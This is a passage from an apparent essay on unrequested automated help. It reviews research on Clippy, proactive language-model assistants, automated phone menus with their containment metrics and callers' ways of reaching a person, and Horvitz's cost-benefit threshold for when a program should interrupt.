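|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | None | None | 6.4 | 4.6 | 972 |
| Some wrong answers | 2 in 5 | None | 5.8 | 5.3 | 955 |
| Many wrong answers | Half | None | 4.6 | 5.1 | 867 |
| Irrelevant suggestions | None | Half | 6.2 | 4.2 | 843 |
| Competent, with a help screen | None | None | 6.3 | 5.0 | 519 |

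When half of the assistant's answers were wrong, its rating fell to 4.6, and all but one student in the group complained about its usefulness. When two in five were wrong, the rating was not significantly lower than for the competent assistant, and students often blamed themselves for speaking unclearly or choosing the wrong words. In that group the assistant always gave the right answer if the student immediately repeated the question, while in the group with more errors it could be wrong twice in a row.

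Bad suggestions mattered much less than bad answers. Students who got irrelevant suggestions half the time rated the suggestions 4.2, compared with 4.6 for the competent assistant. Neither these ratings nor the ratings of how annoying or intrusive the assistant was differed significantly between the five groups. One student said the usefulness "far exceeded the occasional annoyance". The researchers think people forgive a bad suggestion more readily than a bad answer because they don't expect a program to guess correctly what they are doing.

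This result doesn't fit well with the view that Clippy failed because its advice was irrelevant. But each group had only about ten students, so the study could have missed a real difference, and the competent assistant's suggestions weren't rated highly either. Thirty-one students had no help screen and heard only suggestions that the researchers considered relevant. Nine of them still thought some were irrelevant. Four of the nine said the advice came too late, after they had done the job the long way. Three found it distracting in the middle of a task.

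Similarly, people in a 2001 experiment by Mackay learned as many text editor commands from random suggestions as from relevant ones. Mackay advised developers to stop refining the rules for choosing suggestions and give users a switch to turn them on and off. Xiao and colleagues point out a weakness in her design, since some of the random suggestions may have been relevant by chance.

Four students in the 2004 study objected to the interruptions even though they had received only relevant suggestions, calling the assistant's behavior "interfering" or "annoying". One of them said that "the whole concept is that you are controlling everything" and that he would rather not deal with the assistant even if it helped him in the long run. This objection is close to Shneiderman's position. It was a minority view in the sample, but four in every fifty Office users would be a great many people.

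The group with the help screen did best. These ten students could ask the assistant or press a key to see a list of all the commands. Three used only the assistant, three used only the list and four used both. They averaged 519 keystrokes to issue their commands, compared with 843 to 972 in the other groups. They were also faster, but not significantly. Their performance varied little with the kind of help they used, so the researchers credit having a choice. The group was very small for that conclusion, but the students gave sensible reasons for their preferences. One felt "pretty dumb" talking to a computer, and another found speaking more natural than switching screens.

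Both experiments tested students at a technical university who were earning course credit, and average editing times ranged from about 13 to 27 minutes. The students were learning an unfamiliar program, which is when advice is most useful. An office worker who had used Word for years and just wanted to finish a letter had less to gain. She also got the same offer week after week, while no student in the 2003 experiment heard the same suggestion twice. The hidden experimenter understood what people were doing better than any software of the time could, and Xiao and colleagues describe the 2003 results as an upper bound. The results are good evidence that people can welcome unrequested help, but they don't show that Microsoft could have built an assistant that provided it.

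### Labels, manners and the feeling of being watched

For his 2003 thesis, *Why People Hate the Paperclip*, Stanford undergraduate Luke Swartz interviewed Word users and ran an experiment with different versions of an agent. Labels affected how people saw an agent, whether the program supplied the label or users already had it in mind. An agent's appearance and behavior could also affect people's responses, such as whether it was a character, was polite or told jokes. These effects depended partly on the label. Users may react differently to a joke from an agent they think of as a companion than to the same joke from one they think of as a help menu.

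*About why people hate Clippy* (2009), a blog post by Nicolas Nova, quotes Swartz's finding from the interviews that beginners, the people the Assistant was meant to help most, were at least somewhat confused about what it was supposed to do. The Georgia Tech experiments could not have found this problem, because the experimenters explained the assistant to students before they started. Swartz notes that beginners tend to look for a person to ask, not for help from the computer, so Microsoft needed to introduce the Assistant to them properly.

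Some experienced users had a different misunderstanding. They thought the Assistant was responsible for things Word did by itself, such as automatic formatting. Swartz argues that they were so used to programs that acted only when told to that they credited any independent action to the one visible agent. A user who saw automatic formatting produce something like Postrel's runaway outline while Clippy smiled in the corner could easily have blamed Clippy. Some of the hatred of Clippy may therefore have been hatred of another feature. It would still have been a reaction to losing control, and a sharper one, because automatic formatting changed the document, while Clippy's letter tip only offered help.

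Swartz concluded that Clippy failed in both concept and implementation. The Harvard Crimson's *What Not to Do With a Paper Clip* reports that he called it "almost a textbook case" of how not to design such an agent and considered the offer to help with letters its main fault. He thought agents should leave users feeling in control and follow human rules of etiquette. Some of his interviewees found the Assistant helpful or entertaining. Swartz had tried all the characters and liked some of the animations, but kept his own Assistant turned off.

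The Assistant sat on the screen and appeared to watch people work, which may have been unpleasant whatever it said. Rickenberg and Reeves tested this in 2000. Reeves was one of the two Stanford researchers whose work had encouraged Microsoft to use characters. As Xiao and colleagues summarize the experiment, people whose animated character monitored them were more anxious and made more mistakes than people whose character ignored them, though the size of the effect depended on the user's personality. This supports Shneiderman's point about anxiety, and neither bad advice nor an interruption caused the effect. But it does not fit easily with the Georgia Tech results, because that assistant blinked in the corner throughout and students with it did about as well as students with a manual. Perhaps people mind a character only when it seems to be judging them, but neither experiment tested that.

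The other Stanford researcher, Clifford Nass, tried to make Clippy likable without improving its help. In *The Man Who Lied to His Laptop*, written with Corina Yen, he says he searched the social science literature for ways unpopular people make friends and found that the most powerful was to create a scapegoat. His version of Clippy asked after each suggestion or answer whether it had been helpful. If the user clicked "no", Clippy said it was angry and opened an email complaining to Microsoft about its help system. After a couple of minutes, it urged the user to be tougher. Nass showed the system to 25 computer users and reports that all of them "fell in love" with it.

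The result suggests that manners can change how people feel about help that is no better than before. But Nass describes no comparison group, and the joke was new to everyone who saw it. The original Clippy had also amused people at first. Nass's version asked for the user's opinion, accepted that it had failed and took the user's side, and any of these changes could have won people over. An office worker on a deadline might have been less pleased to be told to write a second, angrier email.

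### The same question with language models

Assistants built on language models can now give unrequested advice without a hidden person, and several groups of researchers have tested how people react. In *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, Harari and Amir (2025) asked whether unrequested help hurts people's pride. They had 761 American workers imagine preparing a presentation for a client. Some imagined asking for help, and others read that a helper had offered it unprompted. The helper was either ChatGPT or a colleague called Taylor. The participants then rated statements such as "This helper makes me question my competence", and the researchers averaged the ratings into a score for how threatening the help felt.

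People rated unrequested help from ChatGPT 2.70 for threat and requested help 2.37, a small but statistically significant difference. The difference was larger for help from Taylor, the colleague, at 2.83 against 1.83. Unrequested help was about as threatening from a person as from a machine, so this part of people's dislike of Clippy may have had little to do with its being a program. But people found requested help more threatening from ChatGPT than from Taylor, and on average they were less willing to accept ChatGPT's help whether or not they had asked for it.

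A second experiment, with 571 workers, tested whether asking permission helps. An imaginary PowerPoint add-on either offered to produce some ideas and waited for an answer, or announced that it "took the liberty" of drafting the presentation. Workers found both more threatening than help they had requested, and the difference between the two was not significant. Designers often add a confirmation box to give users control, but this result suggests that users already feel threatened by the time they see it. However, participants in both experiments were reacting to a description of an interruption and received no actual help, much like the Georgia Tech students who had to imagine proactive advice and mostly turned it down.

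In *Assistance or Disruption?*, Pu, Lazaro and colleagues (2025) had eighteen programmers each use three working versions of an AI assistant. One version waited for requests, while the two proactive versions also started conversations and edited the code. One of the proactive versions had a cursor that showed where the AI was working. On a scale from 1 to 7, the programmers rated disruption at 1.56 for the version that waited, 4.61 for the proactive version without the cursor and 3.78 for the one with it. The researchers say the cursor and related features reduced disruption, but the difference between the two proactive versions was not statistically significant.

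Unlike the 2003 experiment, this study found that unrequested help was much more disruptive than requested help. The programmers were solving harder problems, and their assistant changed their work instead of just talking. Its timing was also worse. It sometimes spoke up when the programmer had stopped typing, on the assumption that an idle person has attention to spare, but participants said they were usually thinking when idle. Horvitz's group had treated a sudden pause as a possible sign that someone needed help, and nearly thirty years later pauses were still hard to interpret.

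The proactive versions also had advantages. Programmers using them took less than 20 seconds on average to understand what the AI had done, compared with about 35 seconds for the version that waited. Programmers took up 53% of the 398 unrequested interventions, the researchers classed only 12% as disruptions, and the rest were ignored or went unnoticed. The time to finish a task did not differ significantly between the versions. Some programmers wanted the AI to step in when a test failed, but two opposed this because they feared it would complicate their debugging.

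People also welcome help more when they want the task done for them. One player in Li and colleagues' study of a puzzle game complained that the AI "was telling me the answer before I asked it", while a student in the 2003 experiment praised the assistant because "it answered questions before I had to ask". The student wanted to finish correcting a document to someone else's instructions, whereas the player wanted to solve the puzzle. Li and colleagues found that players who complained about interruptions rarely objected to the content of the advice.

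Writers can also welcome unrequested help with one part of a piece of work and resent it with another. A participant in *Towards Cognitive Process-Aware Proactive Writing Support* (2026) appreciated unrequested suggestions about phrasing, but felt that "my territory was invaded" when the program offered ideas about themes. In *When May I Help You?* (2026), groups solved puzzles with a robot that either volunteered help or waited for a request. Among the 42 participants who had experience with language models, those with the waiting robot finished the second puzzle in 581 seconds on average, against 906 for those whose robot volunteered. On the fourth puzzle, those with the volunteering robot were faster, at 455 seconds against 666, so testing only one of these puzzles could have given a misleading impression of proactive help.

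Presentation can make an interruption easier to bear. Participants in *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (2026) did not find it intrusive when suggestions appeared as a small icon beside the text and faded if ignored. The 20 people who tried the assistant in *ProAgent* (2025) preferred concrete information, such as an arrival time or a price comparison, to being asked whether they needed help, which they often saw as an unnecessary interruption. Clippy's letter tip opened with such a question, and users had to accept the offer before they could find out whether the help was any good.

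Very few of these studies lasted more than one session. An exception, *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues, 2026), followed professional programmers for five working days on their own projects. An assistant in their editor offered to improve the code at three kinds of moment. The programmers took up 52% of the offers made just after they had recorded a finished set of changes. They dismissed 62% of those made after they had rejected an edit by the AI, which one programmer said felt "like advertisement".

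The rates hardly changed over the five days, and Kuo and colleagues take this as a sign that people did not tire of the repeated offers. But the number of active users fell from 18 on the first day to 8 on the fifth. The rates may have stayed level because people who found the offers tiresome had stopped using the editor, though some may have just been busy. Eight participants chose to keep using the feature after the study, an encouraging result for JetBrains, which makes the editor and employs the two lead researchers. In 2004 Xiao and colleagues called for longer studies with harder tasks, and Harari and Amir were still calling for them in 2025.

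## Automated phone systems and the record of calls

Companies can log what thousands of callers with real problems did on their automated phone systems, which gives a different kind of evidence from laboratory tests. Many of the published analyses come from firms that sell phone systems or advice about them and so have an interest in the results.

### How a phone menu handles a call

Suppose a woman calls her phone company about a charge she doesn't recognize. *System and method for assessing a call center*, a patent by Peterson, Suhm and colleagues, describes the equipment that handles such a call. The public phone network delivers the call to the company's switch, which passes it to a computer. The computer plays a greeting and a list of options, and she presses 2 for billing. Each key produces its own pair of tones, which a decoder turns back into a number. The program's next step depends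 on that number and her place in the menu. It may play another list, ask for her account number or transfer the call.

Once she enters her account number, the computer can find her record in a database and read out her balance. If that is all she wanted, she can hang up without speaking to an employee. To dispute the charge, she needs a person, so the switch puts her in a queue for the group of employees that matches her choices. The employee who eventually answers may deal with her bill, or may find that she pressed the wrong key and transfer her to another queue.

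The possible paths through an automated phone menu branch like a tree. Vonage, which sells phone systems, concedes that a caller who chooses the wrong option might have to start over.

### From keypads to conversation

Phone companies had been looking for ways to save their operators' time. The patent *Automated operator assistance calls with voice processing* describes how operators handled collect calls, which the recipient pays for. An operator had to find out what the caller wanted, wait for the recipient to answer and check that they would accept the charge. Because these calls used "a large amount of expensive operator work time", the patent proposed a machine that recognized spoken commands.

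Most people first encountered automation through touch-tone phone menus, which need no speech recognition. *Speech-Enabled Interactive Voice Response Systems*, a tutorial for engineers from the International Engineering Consortium, lists stock trades, travel arrangements and banking among their uses. Later, some systems could recognize a few spoken words. Boyce's *Natural Spoken Dialogue Systems For Telephony Applications* describes a prompt that told callers to say "collect", "operator" or one of three other phrases. Callers no longer had to remember which number stood for which option, but they still had to listen to the list.

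In the 1990s Boyce and other researchers at AT&T tried to get rid of the list with a system that asked, "How may I help you?" Gorin, Riccardi and Wright wrote in *How May I Help You?* (1999) that the machine should act on "what people actually say" rather than what its designers would like them to say. To learn what people said, the team collected 10,000 callers' replies to human operators who greeted them with the same question. Riccardi, Gorin and colleagues report in *A Spoken Language System for Automated Call Routing* that the replies averaged 19 words. People had sorted them into 14 types of request and a category for everything else.

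The researchers used 8,000 of these replies to train the system. It recognized only about half of the words in new replies, but it didn't need them all, because it had learned which phrases went with which type of request. In Boyce's example, a caller says, "I just made a call to a wrong telephone number." If the system recognizes "wrong" as "long", it can still identify this as a request for credit, because people who want credit also tend to say "I just made".

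Boyce reports that the system could classify 97% of requests correctly while getting 32% of the words wrong. Riccardi and colleagues explain that the system could pass a call to an operator instead of classifying the request, and that its accuracy improved as it did this more often. Boyce does not say how many calls it had to pass on to reach 97%, so the figure does not show what share of callers it could serve.

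The AT&T team also wanted callers to know that they were talking to a machine, since people who thought they had reached an operator made long, complicated requests. In a Wizard of Oz study with 545 callers, a long greeting explaining that the system was a machine made requests shorter, and the same greeting in a robotic voice made them shorter still. Callers who heard either greeting were less happy with the service. They may have disliked hearing that it was a machine, but the greeting was also long, and the robotic voice was unpleasant. In a later study, a brief sound effect before the short greeting worked about as well as the long explanation.

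*Semantic Information Processing of Spoken Language*, by Gorin, Wright and colleagues, describes the team's move from operator services to the more complex requests of customer care. Such systems still sorted callers into categories their designers had fixed in advance. The newest generation, voice agents built on language models, can compose replies and follow a conversation over several turns. McKinsey's *Why IVR still matters in an AI world* describes the most advanced companies as adding conversational AI to their existing phone systems, so one call may pass through more than one generation of technology.

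### Faults of a spoken menu

A caller hears nine menu options one at a time, while on a screen she could see them all at once and compare them. She has to decide whether to accept the second option, which might be right, or wait for something better. *Can IVR Destroy the Customer Experience?*, from the call center trade organization ICMI, puts the number of options most people can remember at three or four. It describes the common experience of listening to the whole list and then realizing that the closest match was near the top.

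The caller also can't see where she is in the menu or how much of it is left. In *What's wrong with IVR system service?*, Ellway (2016) reviewed earlier research and the language that journalists and the trade press use about phone systems. Journalists and the trade press describe the system as an enclosed place where callers get stuck or lost and try to escape. Ellway attributes the confusion to callers having nothing to look at, and recommends giving them a visual version of the menu. The argument is plausible, but the paper is theoretical and does not test whether a visual menu reduces callers' frustration.

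In a 2002 experiment, Delude asked 22 students and 22 older people to do one task on each of six phone systems. *Cool stuff and UX resources*, a newsletter from the design consultancy Human Factors International, summarizes the results. Among the students, 82% completed at least five tasks, compared with 32% of the older people. Half of the older people completed only one or two. Both groups struggled with jargon, unclear choices and options that came too fast, but the older people did much worse, mainly because they could rarely recover from a mistake. The one system that took spoken input had the highest success rate, even though it required more choices than most of the others. Because the test included only one such system, its success could also have come from some other part of its design.

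Better memory would not help a caller whose problem isn't on the menu. In Speech Technology's *Lessons Learned from Deploying Natural Language Call Routing*, the speech scientist Bernhard Suhm describes customers who want to disconnect their phone because they can no longer afford it. Some choose "moving" and others choose "other", both reasonable guesses at how the company has organized its departments. Even a columnist who writes about phone system design recalls having this trouble, in Speech Technology's *The Designer as Customer*. The columnist had to listen to a credit card balance and minimum payment before reaching a menu on which no option "faintly resembled" the problem, and then pressed zero.

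Speech recognition removes some of these difficulties but adds the risk of being misheard. Suppose a system understands 90% of callers' answers and a call takes five answers. If errors are independent, the chance that it understands all five is 0.9^5, or about 59%, so roughly four callers in ten would face at least one mistake.

Real systems often did worse than 90%, especially with numbers. Suhm's *Design Techniques to Increase Robustness of Telephone Speech User Interfaces* gives accuracy for entering digits as 80-90% with the keypad and 60-75% by voice. Even at 75%, a caller who had to speak two numbers would enter both correctly on the first attempt only 56% of the time.

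The errors are probably not independent, however. In a trial that Suhm describes, the system rejected 14% of callers' answers to its opening question because it could not recognize them reliably. Callers who had stayed silent or whose answers it could not classify then heard a second question, which included short examples to copy, and the system rejected 39% of the answers to it. Suhm says that background noise and strong accents make some callers hard to understand. If the system keeps mishearing the same people, more callers will have no trouble than the simple calculation suggests, but a minority will find the system almost unusable. The company's average could look respectable even though those callers had good reason to hate the system.

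Callers who get past the machine may have to repeat to an employee what they have already entered. Peterson and Suhm (2005), in *Apparatus and method for quantifying an automation benefit*, describe software that counts how often this happens. Unlike most faults of these systems, this one benefits nobody. The company wanted the machine to collect the account number so that an employee wouldn't have to, and it loses that saving every time an employee asks for the number again.

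### Studies of real calls

In 2002 Suhm and colleagues at BBN Technologies, a research company, published a comparison of touch-tone menus with an open-ended question on a working customer service line. According to Human Factors International, 95,904 callers heard the touch-tone menu, while a random subset of 3,759 were asked to say briefly why they were calling. Both systems then sent the caller to an employee or an automated service.

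| | Touch-tone menu | Open question |
|---|---|---|
| Callers who made a choice or described their problem | 75.1% | 88.5% |
| Average time to route the call | 35.9 seconds | 16.5 seconds |

The other 24.9% of touch-tone callers pressed 0 immediately to get out of the menu. Only 11.5% of callers failed to answer the open question. The two rates should have been about the same if people were simply refusing to deal with machines, so about half of those who rejected the menu would probably have cooperated with a machine that let them describe their problem.

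Some callers may have mistaken the recording for a person, which would weaken this conclusion, but the length of their answers suggests that most knew it was a machine. In the trial Suhm describes, which was probably the same one, answers to the open question averaged 7.7 words, while AT&T's callers had used 19 words with human operators. The comparison is rough because Suhm's callers had been asked to be brief.

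The open question correctly identified the reason for 78% of calls. Human Factors International gives 70-75% as typical for a well-designed touch-tone menu. The difference is modest, but each wrong transfer wasted about 164 seconds of the caller's time. If a menu misdirects 25-30% of callers, the average caller loses 41 to 49 seconds, more than they spend in the menu. Callers also preferred the open question in follow-up surveys. BBN had developed this technology and belonged to the phone company Verizon, so independent replication would have been valuable. However, callers also pressed zero less often, and they had no reason to do that for BBN's benefit.

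Open questions worked better for some calls than for others. In his Speech Technology article, Suhm reports that a system with more than 40 categories recognized common reasons for calling much better than rare ones. Many callers also gave vague answers, such as that they had a question about their bill. With an open question, the machine had to match the problem to a department, which callers had previously done themselves, and it could not do this without enough information.

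BBN's analysts followed calls from beginning to end to find out whether they had gone to the right place. They compared the keys each caller pressed with the reason the caller later gave an employee. One case involved a new automated service for ordering phone directories. Fewer than 1% of callers wanted a directory, and only 0.1% of calls reached the service through the complicated menu. The low use is weak evidence that callers rejected the service, since so few found it.

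Nexidia (2010), which sold software for analyzing recorded calls, studied more than 20 projects from 2008 and found that callers asked for an employee in 23% of calls to a typical automated system. That is close to the share of touch-tone callers who pressed 0 in Suhm's study, but callers can ask for an employee at any point and for many reasons, and some will have needed something that only a person could do.

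In a later experiment, reported in *Effects of Voice-Based Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Customer Service*, Wang, Huang and colleagues studied what happened when a large telecommunications company replaced its old menus with an AI system that callers could talk to. Calls became longer, at least at first, but customers complained less. Complaints fell more among older customers and among people who had used the old system a lot. The result for older customers fits Delude's finding that older people had the most trouble with menus. When the AI failed to recognize what customers said, they were more likely to ask for a person and to complain.

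Poor help explains the results better than a dislike of machines or long calls. Customers complained less about the more capable machine and more when it misheard them. If they had mainly disliked machines or long calls, complaints should have gone up. The results do not show how the AI would have compared with an employee who answered immediately.

Repeat calls are harder to study. Peterson and colleagues complain that the standard reports of the time counted how often callers reached each prompt, without linking those counts to particular calls. A caller who gave up on a menu and tried again later would have added to the counts twice, and the report would not have shown that the same person had called back.

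### How giving up came to count as success

The same standard reports also counted every call that ended inside the automated system as "resolved", according to Peterson and colleagues, even if the caller had learned nothing useful. Peterson and Suhm give an example based on 3,636 calls to a hypothetical call center. The system dealt completely with 2% of the calls, and in another 18.7% the caller hung up without getting anything useful. A standard report would have credited the system with resolving 20.7% of calls, but nine out of ten of the calls it counted as resolved would have been from people who gave up. The numbers are illustrative, but Peterson and Suhm had analyzed enough real call centers to know what was realistic.

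The containment rate has the same flaw, although some companies present it as a measure of solved problems. Twilio's *IVR analytics*, a guide from a communications software company, describes containment as the percentage of callers who "resolve their issues" without an employee, but its formula counts every call that stays in the automated system. Contact Center Pipeline (2025), a trade magazine, reports rates from 35% to 85% across companies, and some of that variation may reflect how many callers hang up.

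Companies pursue containment for the savings, which can be large. ABC News' *To Vent Customer Service Frustrations, Press '1'* (2005) reports that in 2005 a call handled by a person cost up to a dollar a minute in the United States and about 40 cents in India, while one handled by a computer cost less than 15 cents. *IVR Optimization Improves Service and Reduces Costs* (Fluss, 2017) gives $3.00 to $6.50 for a typical call to an employee and 3 to 25 cents a minute for an automated one. McKinsey's *Getting the best customer service from your IVR* describes a North American financial institution whose phone system handles more than ten million requests a year and saves it around $100 million. McKinsey also observes that many organizations track only containment and do not measure customer satisfaction.

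A company can raise its containment rate by solving more problems or by making employees harder to reach. CCW Digital's *The Business Case for IVRs and Automated Speech Recognition* estimates that a US company with more than 100 phone employees would save over $500,000 a year on average if better technology cut the number of callers pressing zero by 5%. A company that disabled the zero key would save much of the same amount, at least until customers began to leave.

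Some in the industry have argued for better measures. Tellme's *Measuring IVR Performance*, a paper from a maker of phone systems, calls containment an indirect measure and recommends counting how many callers complete their task. ICMI's *IVR Myths Busted* tells managers to insist on reports showing the exact step at which callers hang up.

Peterson and Suhm proposed measuring how many seconds of employees' time the system saved on an average call. A system gets partial credit for useful steps, such as collecting an account number, and loses time for transfers to the wrong employee. In one of their examples, a new menu saves nine seconds more per call than the old one, which is worth more than $1 million a year to a center with 15 million calls. A system gets no credit for making callers give up, but the measure leaves out callers' time. A menu that took three minutes of a caller's time to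 save 15 seconds of an employee's would still count as an improvement.

### Pressing zero

Callers were getting around the menus long before anyone collected their tricks. Peterson and Suhm mention people who pretended to be calling from an old rotary phone, which can't produce touch tones, so that the system would have to connect them to an employee. The best-known collection came from Paul English, a Boston software engineer who had co-founded the travel website Kayak. In 2005 he published a "cheat sheet" on his blog with ways to reach a person at about ten companies. Readers sent in more, and by February 2006, when he started a campaign and website called GetHuman, the list covered nearly 400 companies and more than a million people had visited his blog in a single month.

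The instructions could be absurd. Taylor (2006), in *Your Call Should Be Important to Us, but It's Not*, describes one bank where callers had to press zero and the pound key six times in alternation. Institutional Investor's *Beating the Phone System* repeats English's warning that some systems hang up on people who press zero repeatedly. In Texas Public Radio's interview *Phone Guide Is a Real Customer Service* (2005), English said that company employees occasionally sent him secret routes because they hated dealing with callers who were already furious. Two staff members at the radio network tested 15 of his shortcuts and reached a person in 56 seconds on average.

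Reporters had less luck in The Seattle Times' *How to outsmart automated phone systems* (2005), spending more than two and a half hours on hold. United Airlines took 16 and a half minutes to answer even with the shortcuts, while a person at Southwest Airlines picked up in 20 seconds. Callers who used a shortcut to get out of the menu still had to wait for an available employee. Some may therefore have blamed phone menus for understaffing, much as some Word users blamed Clippy for automatic formatting.

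English objected mainly to the loss of control. He told Taylor that he was "not anticomputer" and had been a programmer for more than 20 years, but he asked why executives thought they could decide when he deserved to speak to a person. He accepted that machines were good for simple jobs such as checking a flight's arrival time, as long as the caller could press zero at any point. Some of his many visitors probably wanted only to get through faster.

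The industry first replied that pressing zero was a mistake. Angel.com, which made automated phone systems, published five reasons not to do it, and Loose Wire Blog quotes them with irritated comments. Angel.com argued that callers who skip the menu tend to end up in the most general queue, with the longest wait, and then have to explain their problem to someone who can't solve it. An AOL spokeswoman later also warned of wrong queues and repeated transfers. Suhm's findings on the cost of misdirected calls make this a fair point, but it assumes that the menu would have sent the caller to the right place.

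Angel.com also cited a survey as evidence that two-thirds of consumers found voice automation efficient. The blogger found that Nuance, a maker of speech systems, had commissioned the survey, and calculated that the satisfied majority came to about 82 people. At the same time, Angel.com's chief executive, Michael Zirngibl, issued his own cheat sheet for businesses. He advised them never to hide the option of speaking to a person or make callers repeat personal information to an employee. He and English disagreed more about whether companies could be trusted to build a good phone system than about what one looked like.

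In August 2006 English gave the opening speech at SpeechTEK, the speech industry's main conference. Some people had written to the organizer telling him to stop "consorting with the enemy", according to *Speechtek 2006 in Plain English* (2006) by Opus Research, which analyzes the industry. Attendees were more welcoming, and Microsoft and Nuance agreed to work with GetHuman on a published standard for phone systems. Opus Research doubted that the standard would fix much. It cited a list of ten things that frustrate callers, in which waiting on hold came first and only two items involved automated speech technology.

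The results were mixed when the newspaper repeated its test that autumn. The Seattle Times' *Navigating the automated-phone-system maze* (2006) found that waits were somewhat shorter and that one company, Comcast, would call customers back when an employee was free. But ten companies had made their systems worse in a year. AOL's callers had to press zero 18 times. Macy's had promised to make it easier to reach a person, but its system now asked for a Social Security number several times before transferring a call. Years later, Clabaugh's *Businesses love phone menus. People hate them* reported that callers were still pressing zero and saying "operator".

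### Why phone menus outlived Clippy

Clippy's users could turn it off, though not always easily, and still write their letters. Microsoft also had to persuade the same people to buy each new version of Office. But a caller with a wrong charge on her phone bill can't turn off the company's phone menu. She can put up with it, look for a way around it, or give up and pay the charge.

The company that chooses the menu also gets the savings, which appear in its accounts almost immediately. McKinsey's *Transforming interactive voice response systems in utilities* estimates that better containment and automatic caller identification can together cut call-center costs by 10-30% within three to six months. The harm is harder to measure. Taylor quotes Richard Shapiro, who ran a business that surveyed callers, as arguing that customers who speak to a person are more likely to offer useful information,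 try a new product and stay loyal. If he is right, a company that uses a menu loses some of these benefits, but no standard report would have shown the loss.

English hoped that rankings would push customers toward companies that answered the phone. That could work only if customers cared enough about phone service to switch and had a better company to switch to. Nordstrom and Southwest showed that a large company could manage without phone menus, but most did not follow their example.

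Menus also survived because they are useful for some tasks. The Loose Wire blogger disliked them, but he was happy to get his bank balance from a machine and thought it would be "somewhat creepy" to hear it from a person.

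## When automated help costs the user more than it gives

An automated phone system saves most callers time when they want a bank balance, but usually not when they want to dispute a charge. Simple arithmetic shows when a machine will save the caller time. Some companies automate the wrong tasks because they misjudge what their customers want, while others know what their customers want but have other priorities.

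### When a program should interrupt

Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, set out a rule for deciding when a program should step in without being asked. The program can act or do nothing, and the user either wants the help or doesn't, so there are four possible outcomes. Horvitz gave each outcome a value to the user between 0 and 1. Here are some invented values for a woman starting a letter in Word:

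| | She wants help | She doesn't want help |
|---|---|---|
| Program offers help | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Program does nothing | 0.7 | 1.0 |

If she wants help, the offer raises the value from 0.7 to 1.0, a gain of 0.3. Call this gain B. If she doesn't, the offer lowers the value from 1.0 to 0.4, a cost of 0.6. Call this cost C. The program can't know which case it is in, but it may be able to estimate the probability p that she wants help. On average the offer then brings her pB and costs her (1 − p)C, so it is worth making only if

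pB > (1 − p)C.

Rearranging gives the threshold that p has to exceed:

p* = C / (B + C).

In this example p* is 0.6 / 0.9, or 0.67. One unwanted offer cancels out the benefit of two wanted ones. The Excel user in the earlier example, who searched several menus and then paused, had a 40% chance of wanting help, so with these values the program should not have offered it.

An expert gains less from help. If good advice is worth only 0.05 to her and the harm from an unwanted offer is still 0.6, the threshold is 0.6 / 0.65, or about 0.92. The program would have to be right twelve times for every time it was wrong just for the benefit to equal the harm.

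Clippy's letter tip did not depend on any of this. It appeared whenever someone typed "Dear" and a name. A fixed rule like that does more good than harm only if enough of the people who trigger it want help. If 30 out of every 100 do, then with the values in the table, those 30 gain 9 points in total and the other 70 lose 42. The tip would also reappear for a secretary who had already refused it fifty times, although she almost certainly did not want it.

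The quality of the help also matters because it determines B. The wizard behind the letter tip was of little use to most people, so B was small and the threshold for interrupting them was high. Poor help and loss of control are therefore hard to separate even in theory, because a program that gives worse advice needs stronger evidence that the user wants help before it interrupts.

The formula may also explain why few people remember Word's yellow bar, which offered the same help. If the user lost only 0.05 by ignoring the bar, the threshold would have been 0.05 / 0.35, or 14%, and the "Dear" rule could have been sensible.

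Horvitz pointed out that the threshold changes with the situation. An unwanted interruption is more disruptive when the user is concentrating on something else, and less disruptive when she has a large screen, because the new window covers less of her work. He also suggested that a program should be readier to act when the user is in a hurry, since missing out on help would then hurt her more. That is debatable, because people in a hurry also have less patience with unwanted offers. The benefit of help and the harm from unwanted offers could both rise, so the threshold could move either way.

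### Asking first and doing less

Horvitz applied the rule in Lookout, an add-on to Microsoft's Outlook email program. Lookout used the text of each message to estimate the probability that the user would want to schedule a meeting. If the probability was high enough, it opened her calendar and filled in an appointment. It could also ask her first, which did less harm if she didn't want the calendar but was less convenient if she did.

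The option to ask produces two thresholds for the probability that the user wants to schedule something. Suppose opening the calendar has the values in the table, and asking is worth 0.9 if she wants to schedule something and 0.8 if she doesn't. Compared with doing nothing, asking gains 0.2 if she does and loses 0.2 if she doesn't, so it is better above 0.2 / 0.4, or 50%. Compared with asking, opening the calendar gains 0.1 if she does and loses 0.4 if she doesn't, so it is better above 0.4 / 0.5, or 80%. Lookout should therefore do nothing below 50%, ask between 50% and 80%, and open the calendar above 80%. Users could set both thresholds themselves.

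Clippy's letter tip was also a question, so asking first is not enough to keep people happy. The question has to be easy to ignore. One of Horvitz's twelve design principles was to limit the trouble caused by wrong guesses. Users of Lookout could dismiss its question by saying "not now" or closing the message. If they did nothing, Lookout apologized and disappeared, though it waited longer when they were more likely to want the service.

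Another principle was that when the program is uncertain, it should prefer "doing less" but doing it correctly. If Lookout couldn't determine the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar to the most likely week, so even a wrong guess usually left the user near the right page. Both principles reduce C. Users could also call up Lookout at any time by clicking an icon. This reduces B, because a user who can easily get help herself loses little when the program doesn't offer it.

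Lookout could appear as an animated character, so Horvitz evidently did not think characters were the problem. He collected data on how long several users read a message before they wanted to schedule anything, but reports no test of whether people preferred Lookout to a program with fixed rules.

An automated assistant's questions can together demand a lot of a customer's attention. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, tested eight language models on customer service tasks with simulated customers. They counted each question as one unit of the customer's attention, plus up to two more if it was hard to read or unnecessary, such as asking a customer to confirm her only order. When they limited the models to between one and three questions, the attention used fell by 36-73%, and the models kept 86-94% of their task score with unlimited questions. Many of the questions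 had evidently achieved little. But some customers would rather answer a few more questions than accept a worse result, so there is no single right limit.

### Who supplies the numbers?

Horvitz's rule needs a probability, a gain and a loss, and its main weakness is that a program may estimate all three poorly. *PRISM* (Fu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) used a similar threshold to decide when a language model should offer help, and tested it on recorded sequences of people's activity while coding, writing and going about daily life. Three other language models judged whether each offer was welcome, and their judgments matched those of human volunteers 89% of the time.

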